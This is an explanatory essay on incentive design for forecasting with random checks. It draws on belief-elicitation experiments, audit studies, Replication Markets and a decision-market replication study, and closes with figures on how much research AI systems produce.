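Even when payment is likely enough to hold people's attention, they may misunderstand what earns them the most. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize. Students learned the probability (for example, 80%) that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and then reported the probability that the urn was red. Each student made 30 reports, some after seeing balls drawn from the urn, and two of the 30 counted towards an $8 prize.

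For the reports that only required repeating a known probability, the share of false ones depended on what the students knew about the payment:

| What students knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 50% | Of these, reports moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is best, plus the chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
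| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

(The last column is also a share of all reports where the true probability was not 50%. There were 59 or 60 students in each group.)

Students who saw their chances of winning gave more false reports than those who knew only that honesty was best, and the calculator removed only part of the difference. Another group learned the chances of winning only from feedback after each round. In that group, the share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

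The figures make hedging look attractive. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance but reports 70% lowers their chance of the prize from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Their overall chance falls by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the report counts. Some students explained that they stayed at 50% because that gave them a 75% chance of winning either way. The students' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, didn't predict who would misreport. When another group chose directly among the pairs of winning chances, with no mention of reporting beliefs, most still didn't pick the pair with the best overall chance.

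A reanalysis of the same data, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards 50%. The problem extends beyond this rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed other tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports.

Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. They found the same pattern when participants knew only that honesty was best. When participants saw the detailed incentives, the gap in confidence disappeared from their reports.

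Healy sums up the lesson as "Pay but don't explain". For a forecasting project, this suggests telling forecasters that they do best by reporting their true probability, and making the formula available to those who want it. In the group without figures, only one of 60 students asked for the details. But what forecasters are told has to be true, which rules out large cash payments based on the Brier score if they are risk-averse. Forecasters who take part for months will probably work out the rule anyway, and a project that hides too much may lose their trust.

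Organisers who want to explain the rule can present it as a set of simple choices, as *Explaining the BDM* recommends for a related payment method. The simplest correct advice about the random draw is to answer each claim as if it were the one the organisers will check. Unlike a table of payments, this advice doesn't draw attention to hedging.

### Random inspections in the field

Governments have tested random checks with much more at stake. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied road projects in just over 600 Indonesian villages. Officials in some villages learned before construction began that auditors would definitely inspect their project, while elsewhere the chance was the usual 4% or so. To measure theft, engineers estimated what each road should have cost and compared that with what the village reported spending.

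Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% of the cost, a reduction of less than a third. Project officials also shifted some of their misconduct to giving jobs to relatives. Forecasters might similarly shift their effort towards whatever the organisers check and away from everything else.

Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audits by public lottery in 2003. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had already been audited with others that had not. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. This is the effect of having been audited, which may teach officials that the threat is real. Zamboni and Litschig, in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied the effect of the threat, using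 an experiment that raised the annual chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points in some municipalities. They found a drop in irregularities in public purchasing but no improvement in health services.

These programmes changed the chance of an audit but left the penalties much as they were. They don't show what would happen if penalties or rewards rose in proportion as checks became rarer, as they do under inverse-probability payment.

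### From people to AI forecasters

All these participants were people, and many of the results depend on human habits. People may notice a large prize more than its small chance, prefer similar payments whatever the outcome, or lose concentration at home. A company that runs AI forecasters for money can calculate the return on each extra dollar of computing and stop when it falls below a dollar. It would probably follow the effort formula closely, so organisers shouldn't expect a 2% chance of payment to buy more work from it than the expected value justifies.

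If developers instead train a model on its scores, the check probability mainly determines how many results they have to train on. For the 3,000 claims above, they would have only about 60. Once trained, an unpaid model has no earnings to maximise, but describing the payment rule in its instructions might still change its answers. Organisers can test this more easily than Danz and colleagues could with students, by giving the same model the same claims with and without the description and comparing its forecasts.

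## Replication Markets: 3,000 claims and 37 replications to test them

Between August 2019 and September 2020, Replication Markets offered prizes for forecasting whether 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, although replicators would test only a small fraction of them. Its organisers included several of the researchers who had worked out the theory of decision markets and surrogate scores, and they used both. Results on the forecasts' accuracy came out in 2026.

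### How SCORE divided the work

Replication Markets was part of SCORE, the US defence research programme. Liu and colleagues explain that the Department of Defense uses social science to design plans and guide investments, and that studies that failed to replicate had made it less sure of that research. SCORE aimed to give each claim a confidence score, an estimate of its chance of replicating, without the expense of repeating the study.

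The Center for Open Science drew the sample of papers, picked out the claims and organised the replications. Replication Markets and repliCATS, a rival project at the University of Melbourne, collected forecasts from people, while three other teams tried to automate the forecasts. An outside evaluator then compared the scores with the replication results.

Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), reproduces the plan that Replication Markets registered in advance. Under that plan, the market organisers would not learn which claims the Center for Open Science had chosen to replicate, so they couldn't ruin the design by leaking the list to traders.

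### A month of forecasting

Participants forecast the claims in ten roughly monthly rounds of about 300 claims each. For the first week of a round, they filled in surveys on batches of ten claims without seeing anyone else's answers. They gave the probability that a large replication would find a statistically significant effect in the original direction. They also guessed how many other participants would put that probability above 50%, and rated how plausible the claim was in itself. Markets on the same claims then opened for two weeks.

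Each trader received 300 points per round, with up to 30% more for regular participation, and used them to buy "yes" and "no" shares from an automated market maker. Opening prices depended on the p-value in the original paper:

| Original p-value | Opening price of a "yes" share |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.8 |
| Above 0.001 and up to 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.01 | 0.3 |

The organisers derived these prices from the four earlier market projects, where traders had given p-values too little weight. In *Replication*, a blog he kept while leading the project, Charles Twardy puts the accuracy of this simple rule at 60–70%. The low opening prices may also have made traders less optimistic than in the earlier markets. By spring 2020, the average price was about 50%, compared with 63% in the earlier projects.

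Trading was thin, with Liu and colleagues reporting that 218 active traders made 1,729 trades in the first round, or just under six per claim. The four earlier projects averaged about 76 trades per finding, and according to Gordon, 95% of the improvement in their forecasts came within the first 56 trades or so. Many prices in Replication Markets must therefore have reflected the opening rule and a few traders' opinions. One trader could not correct many of these prices, because moving a price from 40% to 60% cost about 58 points, and a full allowance was enough for five such moves in a round of 300 claims.

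### Why unspent points had to expire

A winning share paid one point if the Center for Open Science ran a replication of the claim. If it didn't, "yes" and "no" shares both paid nothing. The organisers expected ten replications per round, which gave each claim about a 3.3% chance of being tested. If a forecaster believed a claim had a 0.7 probability of replicating, a "yes" share was worth 0.033 × 0.7, or about 0.023 points, and a "no" share was worth about 0.01 points.

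The organisers cancelled any points that traders hadn't spent when the market closed. If traders could have exchanged leftover points for money, nobody would have paid 0.4 points for a share worth 0.023. Every trader would have kept their 300 points, and prices would have stayed where they opened. Because points were useful only for buying shares, traders only had to decide which shares to buy.

The 3% chance of a check lowers every share's expected value by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which shares a trader buys first. Suppose a trader gives a claim priced at 0.4 a 60% chance of replicating, and a claim priced at 0.8 a 50% chance. If the first claim is checked, a "yes" share in it is worth 0.6 on average, or 1.5 times its price. A "no" share in the second costs 0.2 and is worth 0.5 on average if that claim is checked, or 2.5 times its price, so the trader buys those shares first.

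Traders can avoid overpaying even though their points expire. The prices of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, and so do a trader's own probabilities, so at least one of the two shares costs no more than the trader thinks it will be worth if the claim is checked. But a small budget keeps prices from reaching traders' beliefs. In the example, the trader buys nothing in the claim priced at 0.4 until "no" shares in the other claim have risen to 0.33, and may run out of points before then. A price of 0.4 might therefore mean that traders agreed with it, or only that they had found better trades elsewhere.

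Replication Markets did not need inverse-probability payment because it shared its prize money in proportion to points. If every claim has a one-in-thirty chance of a check, dividing by that chance multiplies everyone's points by thirty and leaves their shares of the prize unchanged. This works only when all claims have the same chance of a check.

### What the forecasts were worth

The organisers set aside about $9,000 per round for the markets. With ten replications expected, that came to $900 per claim checked and $30 per claim forecast. The average for each of the 218 traders was about $41 for two weeks of trading. If everyone spent all their points, a trader who bought at fair prices could expect about $41, while a skilled trader whose shares were worth 25% more than their price could expect about $52.

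Twardy tells traders that many of them can win at once, because points come from the market maker and not from other traders. If ten people push up the price of a claim that later replicates, all ten gain points. But the money for each checked claim was fixed, so one trader's extra points made everyone else's worth less. Points were therefore worth the least in dollars when most traders had been right, which gave a slight advantage to bets against the majority. Pooling about ten checked claims per round would have reduced this advantage.

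If a careful reading costs a forecaster $5, as in the earlier example of the effort condition, the $30 at stake on each claim could have compensated at most six careful readers. One of the most successful participants instead skimmed 2,578 papers in about 107 hours, or about two and a half minutes each. At that speed, a forecaster would finish a round of 300 claims in 12.5 hours and earn $3.30 an hour from an average share of the market prizes.

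That forecaster finished first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds. No replication results existed yet, so these placings measure success relative to other forecasters rather than accuracy. But they suggest a quick look was enough to compete for the prizes. In two and a half minutes, a reader can take in an abstract, a sample size and a p-value, but is unlikely to find a hidden flaw in the analysis.

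Prizes were only a small part of the cost of the forecasts. A member of the project estimated the costs in the discussion of *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a blog post carrying an invitation from the economist Anna Dreber. Forecasting cost about $660 per claim, mostly in salaries, and a full replication about $10,000. Market and survey prizes came to about $46 per claim. By these estimates, forecasting all 3,000 claims cost about $2 million, as much as 200 replications. The project member hoped to bring the cost below $100 per claim, which would be hard without cutting staff time to almost nothing.

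### Prizes for the surveys

The market prizes couldn't be paid until the replications were done, and Liu and colleagues worried that participants would lose interest. So they spent about a third of the prize money on the surveys and paid it out monthly. They ranked participants using surrogate scores, which don't require replication results. The four highest-scoring forecasters in each batch of ten claims received $80, $40, $20 and $20. The organisers announced the winners only after that round's markets had closed, so that survey scores couldn't influence trading.

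Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after the first prizes, and some winners mentioned their prizes on Twitter and their personal websites. No comparable group went without prizes, so this isn't strong evidence that they caused the rise. Higher participation also isn't evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

Paying only the top four also brings back a contest's temptation to exaggerate. Just before the first regular round, the organisers replaced the Brier score with one based on how each person ranked the claims. Exaggerating every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged, so the change removed the easiest way to gamble for first place. Someone with little chance of winning could still submit an unusual ranking and hope to get lucky, particularly with only ten claims in a batch.

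### How many claims would be checked?

Forecasters heard different numbers of planned checks at different times. The invitation promised that an independent team would choose "about 200" claims at random. The registered plan from the same month included about 100 replications with new data and another 100 checks using existing data, but only those with new data would pay in the market. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, expected checks on about 5% of claims.

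| Source | Number of checks | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan, August 2019 | About 100 | New data, the only checks that would pay in the market |
| Invitation, August 2019 | About 200 | All claims chosen for testing |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | About 250 | 100 with new data and 150 with existing data |
| Amended plan, April 2020 | About 175 | 50 from the first five rounds and 125 from the last five |
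| Gordon and colleagues, July 2020 | About 150 | 5% of 3,000 claims |

Much of the variation comes from a change in what counted as a replication. Some claims can be tested on existing data, such as the same economic indicator five years later. From Round 6, the organisers also used these tests to settle market bets, and they reduced the prize money to $750 per checked claim. If 125 of the last 1,500 claims were to be checked, the chance of a check rose from about 3% to 8%, and the expected prize money per claim rose from $30 to about $62.

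The pandemic then delayed the replications. In 2021, Gordon expected them to finish in 2022, but SCORE did not publish its main results until April 2026. It is unclear how the organisers finally paid the market prizes. Under the original rules, many traders would have received nothing for their best ideas. Someone who put all 300 points into five claims had only a 16% chance that any of them would be checked.

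### Random eligibility, practical selection

The selection of papers for replication was only partly random, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026). In SCORE's first phase, the organisers drew 600 papers at random as eligible for replication, then looked for research teams with the expertise and resources to replicate them. This matching depended on what was feasible. A second phase added 900 papers, all of them eligible. Of the 1,500 papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164, including 139 from the first phase.

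Finding replication teams was much easier for some fields than for others. Teams completed replications for 16% of eligible psychology papers, 9% of economics papers and 7% of political science papers. Forecasters may well have expected this, since an online experiment is easier to repeat than a study of several national elections. In the first five rounds, they also answered a survey question about whether each claim was more or less likely than average to be chosen.

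Unequal chances of being checked matter more in a market with limited points than when each forecast earns its own payment. A winning share paid one point whatever the claim, so a share in a psychology claim was worth about twice as much as an equally promising one in political science. Traders who realised this had reason to spend their points on psychology. They still had no reason to buy "yes" shares in a claim they thought overpriced, so the likely harm was neglect of some claims rather than false forecasts. Gordon's plan includes a test for this that compares traders' final holdings in checked claims with their holdings in the rest.

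False forecasts would become profitable if true and false claims had different chances of being checked and forecasters couldn't adjust for the difference on each claim. Tyner and colleagues think expensive studies could plausibly replicate more often than cheap ones, less often, or equally often. Replications succeeded for 48% of papers when they used new data and 51% when they used existing data, which suggests that the type of test made little difference.

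The 34 replications that teams started but didn't finish are another possible source of distortion. About 49% of the finished ones succeeded. The success rate for all the replications started would have been 41% if every unfinished one had failed, and 58% if every one had succeeded. The true rate is probably much closer to the middle, but a project that pays only on finished checks can't rule out a shift of several points.

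### How accurate were the forecasts?

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared both human forecasting projects with 37 high-powered replications. One of their measures is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each project had several ways of combining its forecasts, which presumably accounts for the ranges:

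| Project | Median AUC | Range | Median accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 | 0.72–0.82 | 73% | 68–76% |
| repliCATS | 0.76 | 0.68–0.81 | 68% | 59–78% |

On 37 claims, 73% means 27 correct and 68% means 25, so the two projects differ by two claims. The Center for Open Science reports a best accuracy of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, which reverses the order in the table, but that gap is only one claim.

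The uncertainty from having so few replications is far larger. If about half of the 37 replicated, an AUC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. For an accuracy of 73%, the interval is 57% to 85%. The forecasters clearly knew something, but 37 replications are too few to tell whether they were modestly or very well informed. The New York Times mentions 132 replications in its account of the experts' predictions. A comparison of that size would reduce the standard error of the AUC to about 0.04.

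Twardy guessed in 2021 that Replication Markets "probably did worse" than the 73% accuracy of the four earlier projects combined. It matched them, although its traders had much less reason to expect payment for any particular forecast. That is encouraging for random checking, but the opening prices, set by the p-value rule, account for part of the result. If the rule alone was right 60–70% of the time, it would have classified 22 to 26 of the 37 claims correctly before anyone traded. The market classified 27 correctly, and a gain of only one to five claims could be luck.

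It's also unclear whether paying for accuracy helped. repliCATS used a structured group discussion called the IDEA protocol, in which participants investigate a claim, discuss it and estimate its chance of replicating, and the organisers combine the estimates with a formula. In its first and last monthly rounds, repliCATS (2020) gave its prizes to the three people who assessed the most claims, with $500 for first place. The last round produced 1,840 assessments of 571 claims, or about three per claim. A project that at least sometimes rewarded volume therefore ranked claims about as well as one that rewarded accuracy. This isn't a fair test of the incentives, because the two projects differed in many other ways, including who took part and whether they could talk to one another.

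### Right on average, wrong about the fields

Before the regular rounds, Replication Markets asked participants to forecast the replication rate for SCORE as a whole and for each field. Gordon and colleagues collected 226 survey responses, 80% of them from academics. The average forecast for the overall rate was 49%, and a market on the same question gave 47%. The replications came out at 49.3% of papers, so the crowd was almost exactly right. The forecasts for individual fields did much worse:

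| Field | Average survey forecast | Papers that replicated | Papers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 43% | 24 |
| Political science | 49% | 52% | 15 |
| Sociology and criminology | 45% | 51% | 18 |
| Marketing, management and related areas | 43% | 47% | 36 |
| Psychology | 42% | 49% | 58 |
| Education | 42% | 63% | 13 |

Participants expected economics to have the highest replication rate and education to tie for the lowest, but economics came last and education first. With so few papers per field, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Tyner and colleagues found no significant variation between fields. Participants also expected the replication rate to rise from 43% for papers from 2009 and 2010 to 55% for those from 2017 and 2018, but the replications showed no significant trend.

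Gordon and colleagues had found that the survey and market forecasts correlated at about 0.94 across the overall rate, the six fields and the five time periods. Both methods drew on many of the same people and the same beliefs, for instance about the low replication rates in earlier psychology projects. The agreement showed that participants shared a view of the fields, but it was not evidence that the view was accurate, and the replications then failed to support it.

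Some of the optimism about economics came from participants interested in the field, who predicted a higher replication rate for it than other participants did. No other field showed a clear difference of this kind. The difference could be due to loyalty, better knowledge of how economists work, or the fairly good results of an earlier replication project in economics. An incentive to be honest would remove only the effect of loyalty.

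### The same replications under thirteen rules

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen rules for judging success to the SCORE replications, as far as the data allowed. Forecasters had to predict the result under one of these rules, which required statistical significance in the original direction. The share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the rule.

The most generous method pools the original and replication data and tests whether the combined result is significant. Every original study reported a positive result, so each claim starts with evidence in its favor. The strictest method checks whether the original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval. A claim can fail this test even if the replication finds a clear effect, because that effect may be much smaller or larger than the original.

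These methods also often disagree about individual papers, with a median correlation of 0.51 between the verdicts of any two methods. But the researchers' own opinions of whether a finding had replicated almost always matched statistical significance, with a correlation of 0.98. So the rule the markets used was at least close to what people in the field mean by a successful replication.

Forecasts that average 49% look perfectly calibrated when replication is judged by statistical significance. The same forecasts would be about 20 points too high under the strictest method and about 26 points too low under the most generous one. The organisers' choice of method can therefore change a forecast's apparent bias far more than most improvements in forecasting could. The replication rate also depends on whether papers or claims are counted. It was 49.3% for papers and 55.1% for individual claims,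 because some papers contributed several claims.

Organisers therefore need to fix the rule before forecasting starts and explain it clearly. Replication Markets stated its rule in advance, but halfway through it changed which kinds of data could settle a bet. The change probably did little damage, because Gordon reports that forecasters had hardly distinguished between the two kinds in the surveys.

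### Were forecasters honest about unchecked claims?

Forecasters did not know which claims would be checked, so they couldn't save their honest or careful work for the 37 that were. If those 37 were a random sample, the forecasters' accuracy on them would also be a fair estimate of their accuracy on the other 2,963. Choosing claims for practical reasons weakens this argument, because forecasters could guess that some kinds of study were more likely to be replicated and may have worked harder on those.

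Accuracy is also an imperfect sign of honesty. If everyone had moved every forecast halfway towards 50%, the AUC would be the same, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. The number of forecasts on the right side of 50% wouldn't change either. To detect the shift, organisers would have to group claims by forecast probability and check how often each group replicated, but with 37 outcomes there are only a few claims per group.

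Most participants had little reason to lie, because they were judging other people's papers and their forecasts didn't decide anyone's job or grant. Replication Markets is therefore better evidence about whether people will take part and make informative forecasts when few claims are checked than about whether random checks can deter someone with a strong motive to mislead.

The change in Round 6, which raised the chance of a check from about 3% to 8%, offers a rough test of whether that chance affects the quality of forecasts. Gordon's amended plan includes a comparison of Brier scores before and after the change. If people had neglected claims that would probably never be checked, their scores should have improved afterward. However, the pandemic began at about the same time and could have changed who took part and how much time they had.

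The small number of replications is an even greater obstacle. If Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across claims and the 37 outcomes are split evenly between the two periods, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the 0.05 improvement from careful reading in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, the organisers would need about 250 replications in each period.

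## A field test in which prices chose the studies to replicate

Replication Markets did not use its forecasts to choose which claims to replicate, although Liu and colleagues hoped that later projects would use forecasts to direct more replications to doubtful claims. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used market prices to select studies for replication. They ran markets on 41 experiments and replicated the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the rest.

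### The rule and the payments

The 41 experiments appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018. Their participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so replicators could repeat the experiments online. In November 2021, 162 researchers and doctoral students, mostly in psychology and economics, traded for two weeks. Each had 100 tokens, worth $50. The market maker was the one described earlier, with *b* set to 100. Traders made about 108 trades per study, compared with six in Replication Markets.

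The traders knew the selection rule. The 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest were certain to be replicated, while each of the other 17 had a 2 in 17 chance, or about 12%. Every study therefore had some chance of being replicated whatever its price, a condition that Chen and colleagues had proved necessary for prices to reflect traders' honest beliefs.

Holzmeister and colleagues also scaled the payments. A winning share paid one token if the study was in the top or bottom group and 8.5 tokens (17 divided by 2) if it was one of the two random draws. Shares in the 15 studies that nobody replicated paid nothing. Together, the two random draws counted for as much in traders' pay as 17 studies from the top and bottom groups. If traders spread their tokens evenly, about 41% of the expected payout depended on those two replications. Traders received their money only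 after the last replication finished in October 2023, almost two years after the markets closed.

### Could a trader gain by pushing a price to the extreme?

Without the scaling, a trader would have had good reason to push a study's price past their own estimate of its chance of replicating. Suppose a study is priced at 60%, a trader believes it has a 75% chance of replicating, and any price above 80% puts a study in the top 12. If the trader stops at 75%, the study stays in the middle group. If the trader raises the price to 81%, the study is guaranteed a replication. The trader then pays more for the last few shares than they seem worth, but all the trader's shares are certain to count.

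| | Honest: price to 75% | Push: price to 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a replication | 12% | 100% |
| Shares bought | 69 | 104 |
| Cost in tokens | 47 | 74 |
| Expected profit if every winning share pays one token | −41 | +4 |
| Expected profit with the scaled payments | +5 | +4 |

If every winning share paid one token, the trader would lose so much by trading honestly that it would be better not to trade on the study at all. Holzmeister and colleagues make the same point in explaining the random draws, writing that traders would otherwise have an incentive to trade only on the studies most likely to be chosen. With the scaled payments, a share is worth 0.75 tokens to this trader whether the study ends up in the middle or at the top, so the trader gains nothing by overpaying to move it.

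However, the scaling equalises only the average payment. The honest trade gives the trader a 9% chance of $295 and otherwise loses the $23.50 it cost. The push costs $37 and gives a 75% chance of $52. Its expected profit is only 55 cents lower, and a sufficiently cautious trader would accept that for a much safer bet. Prices for some middling studies would then probably be a few points too extreme.

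Other traders make manipulation harder. An average of 65 people traded on each study, and anyone who noticed an inflated price could profit by pushing it back. A trader who put their whole endowment into one study would move its price from 57% to 84% and have nothing left for the other 40. Teschner's *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes online experiments in which traders manipulated prices only when they were alone in the market, could move the price far enough, and knew or had strong reason to think that the decision would follow it. Adding a second trader stopped the manipulation.

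Holzmeister and colleagues did not run a second market with a fixed selection rule, so nobody can measure directly how much the rule affected prices. Widespread pushing would have made high prices too high and low prices too low. The top 12 studies had an average price of 87%, and 83% of them replicated. The bottom 12 had an average price of 30%, and 33% replicated. The differences between price and replication rate are in the direction pushing would produce, but they are far too small to distinguish from chance with 12 studies in each group.

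### Prices separated the studies that replicated from those that failed

The replications had an average of 1,018 participants, 3.5 times as many as the originals. Success again meant a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

| Group | Studies replicated | Average price | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 12 | 87% | 10 (83%) | 52–98% |
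| Random draws from the middle 17 | 2 | about 63% | 0 | 0–84% |
| 12 lowest prices | 12 | 30% | 4 (33%) | 10–65% |
| All replications | 26 | 58.5% | 14 (54%) | 33–73% |

The difference between the top and bottom groups is large, but the evidence for it is moderate, with a p-value of 0.036. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.71 and a p-value of 0.008. The team had decided in advance to call a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, and by that standard both results are "suggestive".

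Selecting the studies with the most extreme prices gave the test much more statistical power than a random sample of the same size would have. The team simulated the project in advance using data from the four earlier market projects. The typical correlation in these simulations was 0.67, compared with 0.58 across all the findings in those projects, and the team had a 91% chance of passing its strict threshold. By the usual approximation for correlations, 26 randomly chosen studies would have had a chance of about 64%. Matching the actual design would have taken roughly 40 randomly chosen studies, nearly all of the 41 in the market.

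The observed correlation of 0.51 is also less impressive than it looks, because leaving out most of the middling studies was expected to raise it. It is within the range of the earlier projects, which did not have this advantage. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that they had therefore expected a stronger result.

A survey did nearly as well as the market. Before trading, the same 162 people estimated each study's chance of replicating, with no payment for accuracy. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes and a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.188 for the market. The original p-values had a correlation of −0.40 with the outcomes, because findings with lower p-values replicated more often. The team concludes that simple polls could be a cheaper way to choose studies. But people had to complete the survey to enter the market, so some may have read the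 studies with trading in mind. An unpaid survey with no market to follow might therefore do worse.

Traders were betting on statistical significance, but their prices were also positively correlated with nearly every other measure of replication that the team reported. The exception was a test of whether the replication's effect falls within the range predicted from the original result, which 6 of the top 12 studies and 9 of the bottom 12 passed. Small original studies pass this test easily, even when the replication finds little or no effect, because their imprecise estimates are consistent with a wide range of later results.

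### What the 54% leaves out

The overall replication rate of 54% covers only the 26 studies that the rule selected. The other 15 have prices but no replication results. The rate for all 41 would be 34% if none of those 15 would replicate and 71% if all of them would.

The only direct evidence about the middle group comes from the two studies drawn at random, and neither replicated. Extrapolating from them to all 17 middle studies would give an overall replication rate of 34%, but two studies are far too few to make that estimate reliable. If the 15 untested studies would have replicated about as often as their prices implied, the overall rate would be 55%, almost the same as the published figure. That assumption is plausible because prices matched outcomes well at the extremes, but it relies on the forecasts that the replications were supposed to test.

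Holzmeister and colleagues compare their 54% replication rate with rates of 36% to 62% in earlier projects, and conclude that online experiments replicate about as often as laboratory ones. They warn that their sample is small and comes from a single journal. The selection rule makes the comparison more uncertain still, and the usual confidence interval of 33% to 73% does not account for it.

Replicating studies with extreme prices also reveals less about them. If prices are accurate, the expected squared error of a forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), and a decisive replication removes it. This error is about 0.12 for a study at the top group's average price of 87%, but 0.25 for one at the middle group's average of 57%. Replicating a study from the middle group would therefore have resolved about twice as much uncertainty as replicating one from the top. The team chose the extremes to test whether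 the market worked. For practical use, it suggests replicating the studies with the lowest prices to correct false findings, or those with prices near 50% to learn the most.

The scaled payments would matter even more under a rule that favours replicating studies with prices near 50%. A trader who discovers that a 50% study is almost certain to replicate would move its price to 95% and take it out of the group due for replication. Ordinary payments would then penalise the traders who had resolved the most uncertainty. Under the rule that Holzmeister and colleagues used, strong information tends instead to move a study into a group that is certain to be replicated.

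### Forecasting an evaluator's judgement

A 2019 experiment used a much cheaper check, the opinion of one trusted researcher. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Gooen, Goldhaber and Lagerros asked people to predict how accurate Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for fact-checking books, would judge ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. Van Nostrand spent six hours evaluating eight of the claims, drawn at random after forecasting. Forecasters received a base payment plus a bonus for improving on the group's combined forecast. The average forecast of 19 people recruited through forecasting and effective altruism networks scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own first impressions, after three minutes per claim, and a group of online workers both scored about as badly as giving it a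 5% chance.

The forecasts cost about 20% more per claim than Van Nostrand's evaluations, and according to an estimate in a companion post, each dollar spent on the network forecasters bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on the evaluator. At those prices, having Van Nostrand evaluate every claim would have been cheaper. Random checking saves money when a check costs far more than a set of forecasts, as a replication with a thousand participants does. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare checks, because each claim had an 80% chance of evaluation. The organisers removed the forecasters' probabilities from the notes that Van Nostrand read beforehand, but the arguments in those notes could still have moved the verdicts towards the forecasts.

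### How many random checks does honesty need?

In theory, one randomly chosen replication among the 26 would have been enough to give traders a reason to price every study honestly, provided that the payments were scaled to match. Holzmeister and colleagues note this but used two. Those two were 8% of the replications but provided the only evidence about the middle group.

More random draws would have made the payments depend less on chance and the estimate of the overall replication rate more precise. The table compares designs with 26 replications in total that differ in how many go to the studies with the highest and lowest prices. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated rate for all 41 studies, assuming that half of the studies outside the targeted group would replicate.

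| Chosen by price | Drawn at random | Chance of replication for each remaining study | Tokens per winning share in a random draw | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | 0% | No payment possible | No estimate |
| 25 | 1 | 6% | 16 | 20 points |
| 24 | 2 | 12% | 8.5 | 14 points |
| 20 | 6 | 29% | 3.5 | 9 points |
| 0 | 26 | 63% | 1.6 | 6 points |

Moving four more replications from the extremes to the random draw would have cut the payout per share from 8.5 tokens to 3.5. The honest trader in the earlier example would have had a 21% chance of $121 instead of a 9% chance of $295, and a cautious trader would have had less reason to push the price. But the comparison between high and low prices would have had 10 studies on each side instead of 12.

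A random share of 8% worked in this project because the team could replicate more than half of the studies. If organisers had 3,000 claims and 60 checks, and chose 58 claims by price and 2 at random, every claim not chosen by price would have a chance of about 1 in 1,500 of being checked. Each winning share in a randomly drawn claim would have to pay nearly 1,500 times the usual amount, and few traders would study a claim for so small a chance of being paid. If the organisers instead chose 30 claims by price and drew 30 at random, the multiplier would be 99, compared with 50 if they drew all 60 at random. They could therefore direct half of their checks wherever they liked, but this would roughly double the largest payments and halve the chance that any other claim is checked.

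## Evidence on AI-generated research and on AI forecasters

So far, people have forecast the results of research done by other people. AI systems now do research too, and they can also forecast results and run some of the checks. Planning random checks of AI safety research requires knowing roughly how many claims there will be, how often they are wrong and how much it costs to check one. There are decent figures on how much work AI systems do, but far fewer on how often their findings are correct.

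### How much research AI systems produce

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publishing figures on its own use of AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, though no part of the work ran entirely without people. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time.

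Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. The true shares are probably higher, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

These figures allow only a rough guess at the number of findings. If the agents divide their time the way Anthropic divides its computing, about 3,600 of them are doing safety research at any moment. If each needs a week to produce one testable claim, they produce about 190,000 claims a year. That could easily be ten times too high, since many agents do routine engineering and several may work on one finding. Even 19,000 claims a year from a single company would be six times as many as Replication Markets handled in total.

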